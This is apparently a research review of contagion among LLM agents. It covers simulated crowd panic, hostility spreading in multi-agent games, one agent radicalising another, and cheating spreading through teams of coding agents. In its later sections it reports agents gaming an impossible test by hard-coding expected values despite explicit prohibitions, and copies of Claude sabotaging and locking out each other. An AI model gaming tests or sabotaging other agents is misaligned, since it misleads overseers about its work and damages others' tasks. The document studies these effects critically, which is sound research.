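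Durupinar's prompt is more neutral. It describes other people's behaviour as part of the agent's situation and adds that "how much it moves you, if at all, is your own call". Durupinar accepts that some influence is still built in, because every prompt describes the agent's neighbours. The open questions are how far emotion spreads, which signals carry it, and when it fails to spread.

### A line of people, with and without cues

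The clearest results come from a simulation of 26 agents standing in a lane 80 metres long. Their prompt does not describe where they are or what is happening. Durupinar made four agents at one end highly neurotic and started them in a panic, then ran the scene 30 times with different crowds.

Panic moved down the line at about one metre per second. Among the agents who panicked, each extra metre from the seed agents delayed the onset by 1.04 seconds on average (95% interval 0.67 to 1.53). The panic often died out along the way. Within 12 metres of the seeds, 97% of agents panicked at some point, but this fell to 69%, 31%, 21% and 15% in successive 12-metre bands. A shared model or prompt can't easily explain this pattern, because it would affect both ends of the line alike, and the ends differ only in where they are relative to the seeds.

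In a second test, Durupinar ran 20 crowds through the same scene under six conditions. Agents made facial expressions, gestured and screamed in every condition, but the conditions differed in which of these cues their neighbours could perceive, from none to all. The table gives the average share of appraisals in which a non-seed agent was panicking. The last column rescales this share so that the condition with no cues is 0% and the one with all cues is 100%.

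| Cues that neighbours could perceive | Share panicking | Share of the effect retained |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.60 | 100% |
| Voice only | 0.48 | 77% |
| Gesture only | 0.31 | 43% |
| Movement only | 0.17 | 16% |
| Face only | 0.16 | 14% |
| None | 0.09 | 0% |

This comparison is the study's strongest evidence for contagion. Each crowd had the same personalities, seeds, model and setting in every condition, so anything the agents had in common would have raised panic both with and without cues. The difference of 0.51 is due to what agents perceived of each other, and the remaining 0.09 is the panic they produced on their own. Muting everyone also avoids having to define one agent's influence on another when a third is involved, because the comparison is between whole crowds.

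Voice carried the most panic mainly because it reached the most agents. Agents heard an alarmed voice in 53% of appraisals, saw an alarmed gesture in 31% and saw a fearful face in 7%. They were panicking themselves in 78% of the appraisals where they heard such a voice, 80% where they saw such a gesture and 60% where they saw such a face. Their written reasoning suggests that gestures did better than faces because agents tended to treat a fearful face as somebody else's private feeling, but took a person shielding themselves as a sign of danger nearby. So part of what spread was probably information about a threat. That still counts as contagion in the sense used here, though it is closer to inferring danger from others' behaviour than to catching their mood.

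Durupinar ran the muting test only in the standing line, explaining that the setting itself strongly affects mood in the evacuation and concert scenes, and that a scene at a crowded gate produced too little alarm to compare cues. This choice makes sense for comparing voices with faces, but it means contagion was tested where there were the fewest other influences on mood. Cues accounted for 85% of the panic in the line (0.51 of 0.60), but there is no reason to expect the same share in a building with an alarm ringing.

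The size of the effect is uncertain even for the line. When Durupinar later compared two language models in the same scene, agents running on Gemini were panicking in 23% of appraisals, not 60%. Durupinar doesn't explain the difference.

### When an alarm is already ringing

In the evacuation scene, the prompt places all 24 agents in a building where an alarm has started, which may be a real emergency, a drill or a mistake. One agent begins in a panic. Over 20 runs, average arousal rose from 0.24 to 0.69 and average valence fell from −0.12 to −0.35. To see whether agents were affecting each other, Durupinar fitted a lagged regression, which uses what an agent perceives now to predict how its mood changes by its next appraisal:

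change in valence = β × (share of neighbours alarmed) + terms for the agent's own valence and arousal and for crowding.

The estimate of β was −0.030, and the equivalent figure for arousal was 0.026. Both were statistically significant but small. Going from no alarmed neighbours to only alarmed neighbours predicts a drop in valence of 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Both effects disappeared when Durupinar added terms for differences between runs and for the passage of time within a run. The estimates became 0.002 and −0.008, neither distinguishable from zero. The original figures could have arisen without any influence between agents. Some crowds happened to contain more nervous agents, so in those runs an agent had more alarmed neighbours and was also more likely to become upset itself. Agents also became more alarmed the longer the alarm rang. These two explanations, a hidden trait and a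 shared environment, also appear in the dispute over human networks.

The controls do not rule out contagion. The runs lasted less than a minute and alarm rose with time in most of them, so controlling for time leaves little variation to learn from. Durupinar concedes that the regression cannot separate the explanations, and relies instead on the overall rise in alarm and on a comparison within each run between agents with and without alarmed neighbours. I would expect the ringing alarm alone to cause the overall rise.

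The second comparison controls for differences between crowds but not for time, which matters because late in a run an agent is both more aroused and more likely to be standing near an alarmed agent.

The calm plaza is more informative, although Durupinar intended it as a scene where nothing would happen. Ten agents stroll about, with no alarm and no seed agent. On the few occasions when an agent saw an alarmed neighbour, its valence then fell and its arousal rose. The estimates were −0.095 and 0.078, or −0.074 and 0.072 after the same controls. A shared setting is a poor explanation because no common event was pushing everyone towards panic. But alarmed neighbourhoods occurred in only 9 of the 20 runs, and the regression has no term for an agent's personality. A nervous agent might frighten its neighbours first and then become more upset because of its own personality, in which case their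 alarm would predict its distress without causing it.

The evidence that joy spreads between agents is mixed. At a concert with 14 agents, one of them elated from the start, average valence rose from 0.11 to 0.52 and arousal from 0.16 to 0.83. Having cheerful neighbours predicted a small rise in an agent's valence (0.033, interval 0.002 to 0.063) but a slight fall in its arousal. Durupinar concludes that the excitement came from the concert and not from the neighbours. The evidence that valence spread is weak, because the interval almost reaches zero and Durupinar reports no check that controls for differences between runs and for time in this scene.

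### Panic that nobody started

Durupinar also ran the evacuation scene without a seed agent and varied the crowd's neuroticism from 0.3 to 0.9 on a scale of 0 to 1. Agents were in panic in 30% of appraisals at 0.3, 83% at 0.6 and 92% at 0.9. Durupinar calls the panic in neurotic crowds self-amplifying, citing its gradual growth and a lagged neighbour effect of −0.066 on valence.

That regression controls for an agent's own mood and for crowding, but Durupinar does not report adding the run and time controls that eliminated the effect in the seeded version of this scene. Those controls matter even more here because the runs differ in neuroticism by design. Agents with alarmed neighbours are mostly in neurotic crowds, whose members panic more quickly anyway.

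The growth of panic over time gives a rough indication of how much it depends on contagion. Suppose the agents had no effect on each other, and in every tenth of a run the same fraction of those still calm became alarmed and stayed alarmed. At a neuroticism of 0.9, 33% were alarmed in the first tenth, so 86% (1 − 0.67⁵) would be alarmed by halfway, but 100% were. At 0.6, 10% were alarmed in the first tenth, so 41% would be alarmed by halfway, but 97% were.

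Shared disposition and the ringing alarm could account for most of the panic in the most neurotic crowd. In the middle crowd, panic sped up. Neighbours may have caused this, but so may the agent's own mood, which goes into its next prompt, so even an agent alone in the building might grow more panicked. The halfway rule also adds a short delay, because an agent starting from zero with a target arousal of 0.6 reaches only 0.3 after one appraisal and crosses the threshold on the second. Running these crowds with all cues muted would show whether neighbours contributed to the panic.

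### Fitting epidemic curves

Researchers who study crowds often borrow models from epidemiology. In the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), people who recover can catch the disease again. If I is the infected share, β the rate of transmission and γ the rate of recovery, then

dI/dt = βI(1 − I) − γI.

When β is larger than γ, the infected share settles at 1 − γ/β. In the SIR model (susceptible, infected, recovered), people who recover are immune, so the number of susceptible people shrinks and the infected share eventually falls to zero. In both models, β/γ, called R₀, is the number of people that one case infects in a fully susceptible population.

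Durupinar fitted both the SIS and SIR models to a longer version of the evacuation in which agents gather at an assembly point outside. The panicking share rose from 5% to 47% within 20 seconds, then fell and settled at about 22%, although the final level in individual runs ranged from 0 to 76%. SIS fitted better, with a typical error of 0.076 against 0.128 for SIR. The median R₀ across runs was 1.4. Durupinar gives its interquartile range as 0.18 to 0.34, which can't be right because it excludes the median, and may be the range for the final panicking share instead. A version of SIS in which panic needs a critical mass to spread fitted no better than the plain one.

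The better fit is weak evidence of contagion, because almost any model that allows repeated panic can produce a lasting plateau, while SIR cannot. Even if agents ignored each other, panicking at a constant rate a and recovering at rate γ, the panicked share would settle at a/(a + γ), which is 22% for rates of 0.02 and 0.07 per second. Neither epidemic model reproduces the early peak. A simple explanation is that the prompt has agents hear an alarm inside the building and describes the assembly area as safe.

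### Calm agents and provocateurs

In two further tests, Durupinar varied the number of special agents in the crowd and measured only the other members. Because the experimenter set this number, any change in the others' behaviour must result from it. This makes the tests better evidence than the regressions. Both tests used scenes without a muted control.

The first added calm, organised and sociable agents to the evacuation, who called out reassurance in nearly every appraisal. The rest of the crowd was panicking in 77% of appraisals with no calm agents, 75% with two and 69% with four. Visible signs of alarm fell further, from 46% to 31%. The effect is real but modest, and it may not come from calm spreading. Each calm agent replaced an ordinary one who would probably have panicked, so the others also saw fewer frightened people.

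The second test put angry, disagreeable provocateurs into a crowd of 18 trying to get through a narrow gate. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, high-arousal emotions, so Durupinar told them apart by outward signs such as angry faces and shouts. The table shows how often the other agents displayed each emotion.

| Provocateurs | Anger, disagreeable crowd | Fear, disagreeable crowd | Anger, average crowd | Fear, average crowd |
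|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 3% | 8% | 30% |
| 2 | 47% | 8% | 13% | 34% |
| 4 | 54% | 18% | 14% | 45% |

Anger in the disagreeable crowd was 31% even without provocateurs, because of the agents' personalities and the crush at the gate. Adding four provocateurs raised it by 23 percentage points. In the average crowd, they added 6 points of anger and 15 of fear, so the receiving agent's personality affects which emotion it shows. Some of the added anger may be directed at the provocateurs, which is not quite the same as catching their mood.

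### The same crowd on another model

When Durupinar replaced Gemini with GPT-4o mini, an older model from OpenAI, panic no longer spread along the standing line. In 20 runs, no agent outside the seed cluster panicked. The seed agents themselves showed alarm in only 3% of appraisals, compared with 98% with Gemini.

These runs don't show whether GPT-4o mini agents can catch panic, because the agents were never exposed to any. In a separate test of single appraisals, GPT-4o mini responded to a scene of alarmed people with a valence of −0.49 and an arousal of 0.56, well inside the panic range. Its main shortcoming was insensitivity to personality. It gave nearly the same answer for a neurotic person and a stable person facing the same scene, except when the scene was angry, whereas Gemini gave very different answers for the two. Running the seeds on Gemini and all other agents on GPT-4o mini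 would show whether the GPT-4o mini agents respond to panic.

### Emotion in conversation and in markets

Other experiments test whether emotion spreads through ordinary text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models have Chain-of-Affective*, gave models from eight families 15 rounds of sad news and had them fill in psychological questionnaires. Depression scores generally rose and then levelled off or fell, while fear and aggression scores hardly changed. The researchers then put agents with altered moods into conversations with unaltered ones. They report that emotion spread, that the spread depended on the majority mood and the models present, and that some agents started it while others absorbed or blocked it. The questionnaires rely on self-reports, and a model that has just read 15 rounds of sad news may simply continue in the same tone.

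The tone of a conversation can also drift even when neither speaker influences the other. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on controversial topics and had another model score each message. Between the first and last few turns, positivity rose from 0.16 to 0.48 and negativity fell from 0.31 to 0.13. To separate influence from drift, they compared how a model behaved with a different partner and with a copy of itself. Models flattered more when their partner was Gemini Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5. This is better evidence of influence than two speakers growing friendlier together, but it doesn't measure any influence that two copies of a model have on each other, because that is part of the baseline.

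This matters for the simulated crowds because their members were also copies of the same model. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, drift into spiritual language within the first half of an open-ended dialogue and stay there. A crowd running on one model might build up joy or panic through a similar loop. A comparison with the muted control would correctly identify this as contagion, since the agents have to perceive each other for it to happen, but the same buildup might not occur in a crowd of different models. Not all settings amplify emotion, either. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) found that replies to negative posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, are mostly neutral.

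Panic can also be measured by what agents do. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) simulated the American bank failures of March 2023 with language models as depositors. Distress spread to First Republic, which lost 40% of its deposits and failed, while a sound regional bank lost only 6%. Withdrawals are easier to interpret than a self-reported mood. But the simulation includes a preset discount that reduces spillover to safe banks, so the regional bank's survival was partly due to that setting.

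### Looking for emotion inside the model

All these measures rely on what an agent displays, which can depend on who is reading. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) describes a debate in which agents could also write private messages. One agent publicly changed its vote to "promote" with little sign of emotion, while its private messages became fearful. Its partner's public messages grew more joyful as agreement seemed to emerge. An observer who saw only the public messages would have missed the first agent's fear.

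Internal measures might avoid this problem. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found that a few dimensions of a language model's internal activity capture much of the structure of emotion, and that changing this activity alters how the model perceives emotion in text. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) studied 50 agents who were free to choose their contacts. It used probes, which estimate emotion from a model's internal activity, to score what the agents expressed as they communicated. Pairs who expressed similar and unusually strong emotions when they first met formed lasting relationships at 1.24 times the average rate.

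The similarity came before the relationship, so this is selection rather than contagion. None of these studies tests contagion directly by recording the receiving agent's own activity with and without its neighbours' cues.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the emotion patterns Anthropic's researchers found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 may represent features of a situation, such as how constrained the model is or whether anyone is monitoring it. The researchers derived the patterns from stories about particular emotions, and desperate characters tend to be in desperate situations. If that is right, a "fear" pattern appearing in two agents, even in that recording, could mean only that both had recognised the same danger. The pattern could still affect their work. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) found that models performed best in a moderately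 excited state, 4.7% better than in a neutral one.

### Real crowds and written ones

Durupinar's crowds had between 10 and 26 members, and an agent typically saw one to three others. Real crowds are far denser, and people in them get pushed and crushed, which these simulations hardly tested. The agents' personalities came entirely from the prompt, and when Durupinar removed the personality description, the difference between neurotic and stable agents fell to less than 0.01. Some gestures on the menu were labelled as signs of alarm and others as celebration, so the agents did not have to work out what those gestures meant.

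The model is prompted to role-play a person in a crowd, and language models are trained on many descriptions of crowds. They may be reproducing how people write about panic, including stereotypes about neurotic people, rather than how people behave. Durupinar does not claim to have modelled human crowds and did not calibrate the results against real ones. In *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents*, Marigliano (2026) did compare agents' emotional responses to news events with people's reactions on Facebook. The agents reproduced many of the human patterns but showed less anger.

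The objection that the agents are only acting is less serious for the study of AI agents. In the standing line, one agent's display changed what another did, whether or not either was following a familiar script. But the effect may depend on the script. These agents were told to be a particular person with feelings, and an agent told to fix a bug or negotiate a price may respond quite differently to a frightened colleague.

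## Hostility in games and conversations between models

Durupinar found that the agents' personalities determined whether anger or fear spread in the crowd at the narrow gate. Agents that play games against each other usually get a less detailed role, such as an instruction to compete, but some still finish more hostile than they started. Maria Chang and colleagues at IBM Research call this "misalignment contagion" and report it in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, based on more than 3,500 games. Their results do not separate the influence of other players from the effects of the game itself.

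### Three players, five rounds

Each game had three players running on the same model. In each of five rounds, every player sent one short message and then chose, separately for each opponent, whether to cooperate or defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets nothing. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst result for both. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation gives each player the highest score, so normally only a player who doubts that the others will cooperate has a reason to defect.

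The instructions added that the player with the highest total wins, which makes defection tempting even in Stag Hunt. If all three players cooperate, each gets 8 points in a round and nobody is ahead. A player who defects against both others takes the lead, with 6 points to their 4 each. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the instructions also promised the winner money and threatened the lowest scorer with shutdown.

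The players differed only in their system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The default prompt described a competitive game player who follows the rules. A benevolent version added that the player values cooperation and honesty, and a malicious version told the player to win by any means, lying if necessary.

Before and after each game, the default player answered yes/no questions drawn from a collection with 1,000 questions for each of twelve traits. Six traits were pro-social, such as agreeableness. Four were anti-social: Machiavellianism, psychopathy, a belief that the ends justify the means, and a willingness to manipulate people. The other two concerned risk. A score is the share of answers that match the trait, so a rise of 0.10 means ten more matching answers per hundred. The model gave its second set of answers with the game still in its context window.

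### Separating the partners from the game

In one setting, all three players had the default prompt. In the other, the default player had one malicious and one benevolent partner. The table shows the change in the default player's Machiavellianism score, and the last column gives the difference between settings, averaged over all four anti-social traits.

| Model | Default partners | Mixed partners | Difference | Average difference, four traits |
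|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Let G be the effect of playing at all, whoever the partners are. Let D be the influence of two default partners, and M the influence of a malicious and a benevolent one. If these effects simply add up, the first column measures G + D and the second G + M, so the difference is

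(G + M) − (G + D) = M − D.

The default player had the same model, prompt, questions and games in both settings. The 0.30 for Llama is therefore good evidence that the player's partners changed its answers, and the benevolent partner was not enough to prevent the change.

The first column is harder to interpret. Llama's 0.06 was not statistically significant, but DeepSeek's 0.14 was, and at least three things could have caused it. The first is the competitive framing. The second is the longer context, since models can drift from their usual manner even without a hostile partner. *ContextEcho* (2026) found such drift in long coding sessions, to varying degrees, across 23 models. These games were much shorter, at about 1,200 to 1,850 tokens (word fragments), so length alone is a weak explanation. The third is the kind of conversation. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models stayed close to their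 usual persona when helping with code or writing, and drifted further in therapy-like and philosophical conversations.

The third possibility is that the default players made each other more hostile. Copies of a model can also turn hostile at the same time because they reason alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected together. The agents could communicate, so they may also have influenced each other.

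A game against scripted partners with neutral moves and messages would measure G almost on its own, but this comparison is missing. Without it, the figures give only a range for M. If neither G nor D is negative, G is at most 0.14 for DeepSeek, so M is between 0.11 and 0.25. Under the same assumption, M is between 0.30 and 0.36 for Llama. But Qwen's results suggest that playing might itself lower the score, in which case M could be larger.

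*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) makes a similar comparison, though not to study contagion. A model plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against four fixed policies and, separately, against another agent with a matching set-up. The choice of fixed policy matters because a partner that always defects is not neutral, and one that copies the model's last move returns the model's own hostility. A partner that moves at random does not mirror the model, but it still defects half the time.

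Results from two of the four models give little support to the idea that play makes models anti-social. None of gpt-oss-120b's anti-social scores changed by more than 0.06 in either setting, and most of its pro-social scores rose slightly. Qwen2.5-72B's willingness to manipulate people fell by 0.14 with default partners and 0.12 with mixed ones. It also became slightly more agreeable, though less interested in making allies.

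These differences between models may not reflect how easily each one is influenced. The malicious player ran on the same model as the default player, so a model might look resistant because it plays the malicious role unconvincingly. Pairing a default player on one model with a malicious player on another would separate how easily a model is influenced from how well it plays the malicious role.

Chang and colleagues tested each change against zero but did not test the two settings against each other. They still count a change that is significant in only one setting as a sign of contagion. For example, gpt-oss-120b's belief that the ends justify the means fell by 0.03 with default partners and by 0.02 with mixed ones, and only the first drop was significant. Lyons had objected to the same reasoning in the obesity study. Llama's differences are much too large for this objection to matter.

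### Whether the answers predict conduct

A model that agrees with more Machiavellian statements may not behave in a more Machiavellian way. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to twelve models, including the same Llama and Qwen models, and then tested them on tasks involving risk, bias, honesty and conformity. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction predicted by research on people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-reported agreeableness but had almost no effect on its tendency to give in to a user's opinion.

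Models' answers about themselves matched their behaviour poorly even on a questionnaire written for models rather than people. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things models typically do, such as refusing harmless requests. The average correlation between the models' answers and human ratings of their behaviour was 0.09. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24). This suggests that models' answers mostly describe how AI systems in general behave.

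*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that models' self-reports predicted their behaviour about as well as people's stated intentions do, provided that the questions were specific and the model answered them in the same session as the task. When the sessions were separate, self-reports no longer predicted sycophancy but still predicted behaviour on two other tasks. Chang and colleagues asked their questions in the same session, but about broad traits. Llama's 0.30 might therefore help to predict its next move in that game, but it is poor evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. Data on how often default players defected could have settled part of this question, but the published results give win rates instead.

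In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) connected 104 agents in a network and had neighbours play five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. With agents running on GPT-5.5, the share of cooperative moves was 0.954 when no agents were told always to defect and 0.830 when five were.

That share includes the five defectors. If nobody else had changed, they would have lowered it to 0.954 × 99/104, or 0.908. The ordinary agents' rate must therefore have fallen to about 0.830 × 104/99, or 0.872, which is 8 points below the original. Much of this was retaliation, and one agent noted that cooperation "feels unsafe" after a betrayal. But only about 5% of an ordinary agent's moves were against a defector, so never cooperating with defectors could explain at most 5 of the 8 points. The other 3 points or so must come from ordinary agents defecting against each other. The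 3-point figure is rough because the averages come from only three runs per condition.

The same study also asked agents for their opinions in simulated crises, but with a weaker design. In a financial crisis, one, five or ten extremist agents spread panic. Compared with a survey taken before any interaction, ordinary agents' answers about matters such as withdrawing their money rose by 2.79, 2.80 and 2.76 points on a seven-point scale. Chen and colleagues conclude that a single extremist produces nearly the full shift. But the crisis itself could also explain the shift, since every agent was reacting to it and the number of extremists made almost no difference. Running the scenario without extremists would distinguish between these explanations.

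### Repeating the prompt and restating the traits

System prompts tend to influence a model less as a conversation gets longer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a common explanation, that the original instructions carry less and less weight relative to the growing conversation. To counter this, Chang and colleagues repeated the system prompt before each of the model's turns in the games with mixed partners. They also tried following the repeated prompt with a reminder of the model's initial traits. The table shows the change in Machiavellianism.

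| Model | No intervention | Prompt repeated | Prompt repeated with traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.25 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.08 | 0.07 | −0.19 |

Repeating the system prompt made matters worse, and even turned Qwen's fall into a rise. Chang and colleagues explain that a system prompt describes only part of how a model behaves. A model's usual agreeableness, for instance, comes from training and is not in the prompt, so repeating the prompt does not reinforce it. In these games the prompt began by calling the model a competitive game player, so each repetition also encouraged it to compete. The result is therefore a poor guide to the effect of repeating a system prompt that asks for cooperation.

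The more successful method, called steering with implicit traits, uses the questionnaire that the model answers before play and treats any trait scoring above 0.85 as a core trait. During the game, the program inserts a message reminding the model that it adheres to a statement expressing one of those traits, such as that people deserve kindness and respect. The method needs no access to the model's weights, and it worked better with more frequent reminders. Raising the chance of a reminder before each turn from 50% to 100% cut Llama's increase in Machiavellianism from 0.17 to 0.04.

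These results probably overstate how well the method works. The reminders come from the same collection of statements as the later test, so the model has in effect seen some of the answers. A model that has just read several statements in favour of kindness is also likely to reject Machiavellian ones, whatever it then does in a game. This may explain why anti-social scores improved even though the reminders contained only the model's core traits and no default player had an anti-social core trait.

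The win rates are inconclusive. Default players won more often with reminders than with the repeated prompt alone in three of the four models, but gpt-oss-120b's win rate fell from 41% to 20%. The method also reinforces whatever traits a model starts with, such as Llama's taste for risk, which was among its core traits in 95% of games.

### Hostile openings and deliberate radicalisation

The effect of hostility is easier to isolate in conversation than in a game. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of simulated online discussions that differed only in whether the first agent to reply was instructed to be hostile or constructive. Later agents had neutral instructions in both runs, but wrote more toxic replies after the hostile opening. Topic and thread length were the same in both, so neither can explain the difference.

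*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studied one agent deliberately pushing another towards extreme beliefs. The target agent role-played a person whose age, job, religion and politics came from one of 3,309 respondents to an American social survey. The influencer agent first talked with the target to find a belief that mattered to the person it was playing. The target also picked the least appealing of ten trivial opinions, such as that tea is more relaxing than coffee.

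The two agents then talked for 30 turns. In the resonance condition, the influencer tried to make the important belief more extreme, and in the persuasion condition it tried to do the same with the trivial one. Each condition had a control in which the influencer discussed the same belief neutrally. Every five turns, the target rated how important the belief was, how it felt about supporters and opponents, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would join a violent protest or go to war over it. These questions and answers stayed out of the conversation's history, so they could not affect later turns.

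Both approaches made the target more extreme than its control on every measure. To compare them, the researchers calculated

(resonance − its control) − (persuasion − its control),

which was positive throughout. Resonance also affected related beliefs that the two agents had not been discussing. No single tactic, such as flattery or criticising opponents, worked best on every measure. If agents are easiest to push further in a direction they already lean, then grouping similar agents together would make contagion stronger, so selection and contagion would often occur together in running systems.

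The controls make this better evidence of influence than a before-and-after comparison, but they could also have influenced the target. The researchers told the radicalising influencer that it would spend 80 hours a week and $10,000 a month on the belief, and told the neutral one that it would spend nothing. The target then answered questions about hours and dollars, so it may have been partly copying figures from the conversation. The questions on violence avoid this problem because the influencer's instructions did not mention protest or war. For persuasion, the effect on violent protest was small and appeared only after about ten turns, and answers about war changed with the wording of the question.

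The target was also playing a human. A language model has no money to donate and cannot go to war, and by the end of the resonance conversations, 6% to 8% of replies pointed out that the speaker was an AI. The experiment therefore shows that one model can change how another portrays a person's beliefs. This may matter for personal assistants that imitate their users, the case that most concerns Seckin and colleagues. The experiment is weaker evidence about agents working under their own instructions. Both models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, are also small.

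### Agents with opposed goals

Agents can also become hostile when nobody has told any of them to be. Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model access to one piece of software and asked each to rewrite it in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew the others existed. Each kept finding that its work had been undone, quickly assumed someone was obstructing it on purpose, and began to sabotage the others.

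All three agents in the experiment started with ordinary instructions, so there was no malicious player from whom hostility could have spread. The conflict came from their tasks. As each agent tried to do its job, it got in the way of the others, who mistook the obstruction for hostility and reacted to it. Contagion may have played a larger part later, when real sabotage gave every agent a reason to retaliate. An experiment could separate the two stages by having an automated process repeatedly undo a single agent's work. Any hostility that developed would then be a response to the situation alone.

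The outcome depended heavily on the model. Across 120 runs per model, most conflicts between copies of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never ended. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, some after a lockout. Agents reached a truce when they recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not enemies. In many of these runs, they left written apologies, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to intervene.

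## Cheating in teams of coding agents

Chang and colleagues measured hostility mainly through questionnaires, which may not predict what a model does. Cheating on a programming task is easier to measure because the cheat is in the code the agent submits. Vaid studied how such cheats spread in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and preregistered the design, predictions and analysis of each. Unlike the source agents in Hu and colleagues' work, these agents had not been trained to cheat. In many experiments, Vaid also controlled what each agent could see of its teammates' work, so exposure did not depend on which agents were already inclined to cheat.

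### A test that correct code must fail

Each agent received a programming problem from *ImpossibleBench* in which one expected value in the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed one test. The agent could read and write files, run the tests and submit code, using up to 20 tool calls. Its instructions prohibited changing the tests, bypassing them, or writing special cases for test inputs. If the task was impossible as specified, the agent was supposed to write ABORT and explain why. An honest agent could abort, or submit correct code and fail. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong value for the one input that the test checked.

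In the team conditions, agents could also open the shared record of their teammates' last submissions, usually labelled accepted or rejected. In most experiments the software accepted whatever passed the visible tests, so it accepted cheats and rejected correct solutions. An agent reading the record could learn both that a teammate had cheated and that honest work would be rejected.

A program flagged submissions that it suspected of cheating. Language models then read every flagged submission and a random 10% of the rest, without being told which condition each came from. They counted code as cheating if it named specific test inputs, adjusted a value to satisfy a test, or modified the test file. They counted a general formula that happened to fit the tests as honest. In the first experiment, the models confirmed 78% of the flags. After Vaid revised the program, they confirmed at least 99.4%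 in each of the next six experiments.

### One sentence in the instructions

Much of the cheating in the first round, when teams had nothing to copy, came from the sentence telling agents the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. The table shows Vaid's results with and without this sentence, including the cheating rate for agents who worked alone and never saw it.

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
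|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% | 44% (30 of 68) |
| In a team, empty record | 6% (4 of 68) | 33% |

The four rates don't all come from the same experiment, so the smaller differences mean little. The sentence made a large difference whether agents worked alone or in teams, while having teammates made hardly any, so this is an effect of shared context.

The same sensitivity to wording appears in older models. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of one set of problems when the instructions were loose and 1% when it was instructed to stop and explain any flawed test. On a set of larger software tasks, an option to stop and flag the problem for a human reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9%. Vaid's agents already had such an option, but a third of those in teams still cheated in the first round.

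### Adding a teammate's cheat

Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that did not see one. This 90-point gap overstates the effect of exposure, because 33% of team agents cheated with nothing to copy. Compared with that rate, exposure added 61 percentage points.

When the record contained teammates' real submissions, an agent's exposure to cheating also depended on how tempting the problem was, as in the worked example of faulty and sound tasks. Vaid avoided this in several later experiments by planting a real cheater's code in the record. Most of these experiments had 84 agents per condition, six on each of 14 problems. The agents were fresh copies of one model working on the same problems, so apart from chance, the conditions differed only in what the record contained.

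Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheaters in the record from zero to three, with 78 agents per condition on each model. On one model, one accepted cheater brought the cheating rate to 96%, so a second or third could barely raise it further. The experiment therefore shows that one example can be enough to make nearly all agents cheat, but not whether the number of cheaters matters when each one is less persuasive. A task on which one example raised the rate to perhaps 50% would test this better.

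### Permission or a working method

A teammate's cheat might spread because it shows an agent a method it lacked, or because it suggests that cheating is allowed. The first explanation is not very convincing for this task, because every agent can read the wrong expected value in the test file and write a few lines of code to return it. The lone agents that knew only the acceptance rule found a cheat in 44% of cases. Having a cheat ready to copy would still save effort, and might help an agent that had not thought of one.

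Researchers can supply the method alone by showing agents the cheat without saying who wrote it. In Vaid's first experiment, some lone agents saw the code as an unattributed snippet, while others saw it as a teammate's accepted submission. The snippet removes the teammate and the "accepted" label but may still hint at approval, since working code that comes with a task can look like a suggestion.

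Changing only the label is a better test of permission, because agents still see the method. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labelled accepted, and most copied it even when it was labelled rejected. The label therefore mattered, but removing the system's approval did not stop the spread. This may be partly because some agents concluded that the rejected label was a mistake. Agents were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and they could run those tests and see the supposedly rejected code pass.

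The label was more credible when an AI reviewer read the code and decided whether to accept it. The reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 34% of the agents who then saw a rejected one cheated. Vaid takes this as evidence that rejection offers only partial protection, but the apparent effect of seeing a rejected cheat depends on the comparison group. The rate was 1 point higher than the 33% among team agents with an empty record, and 28 points higher than the 6% in teams without the acceptance sentence. The fair comparison would be with agents who had the same instructions and reviewer but no cheat in the record.

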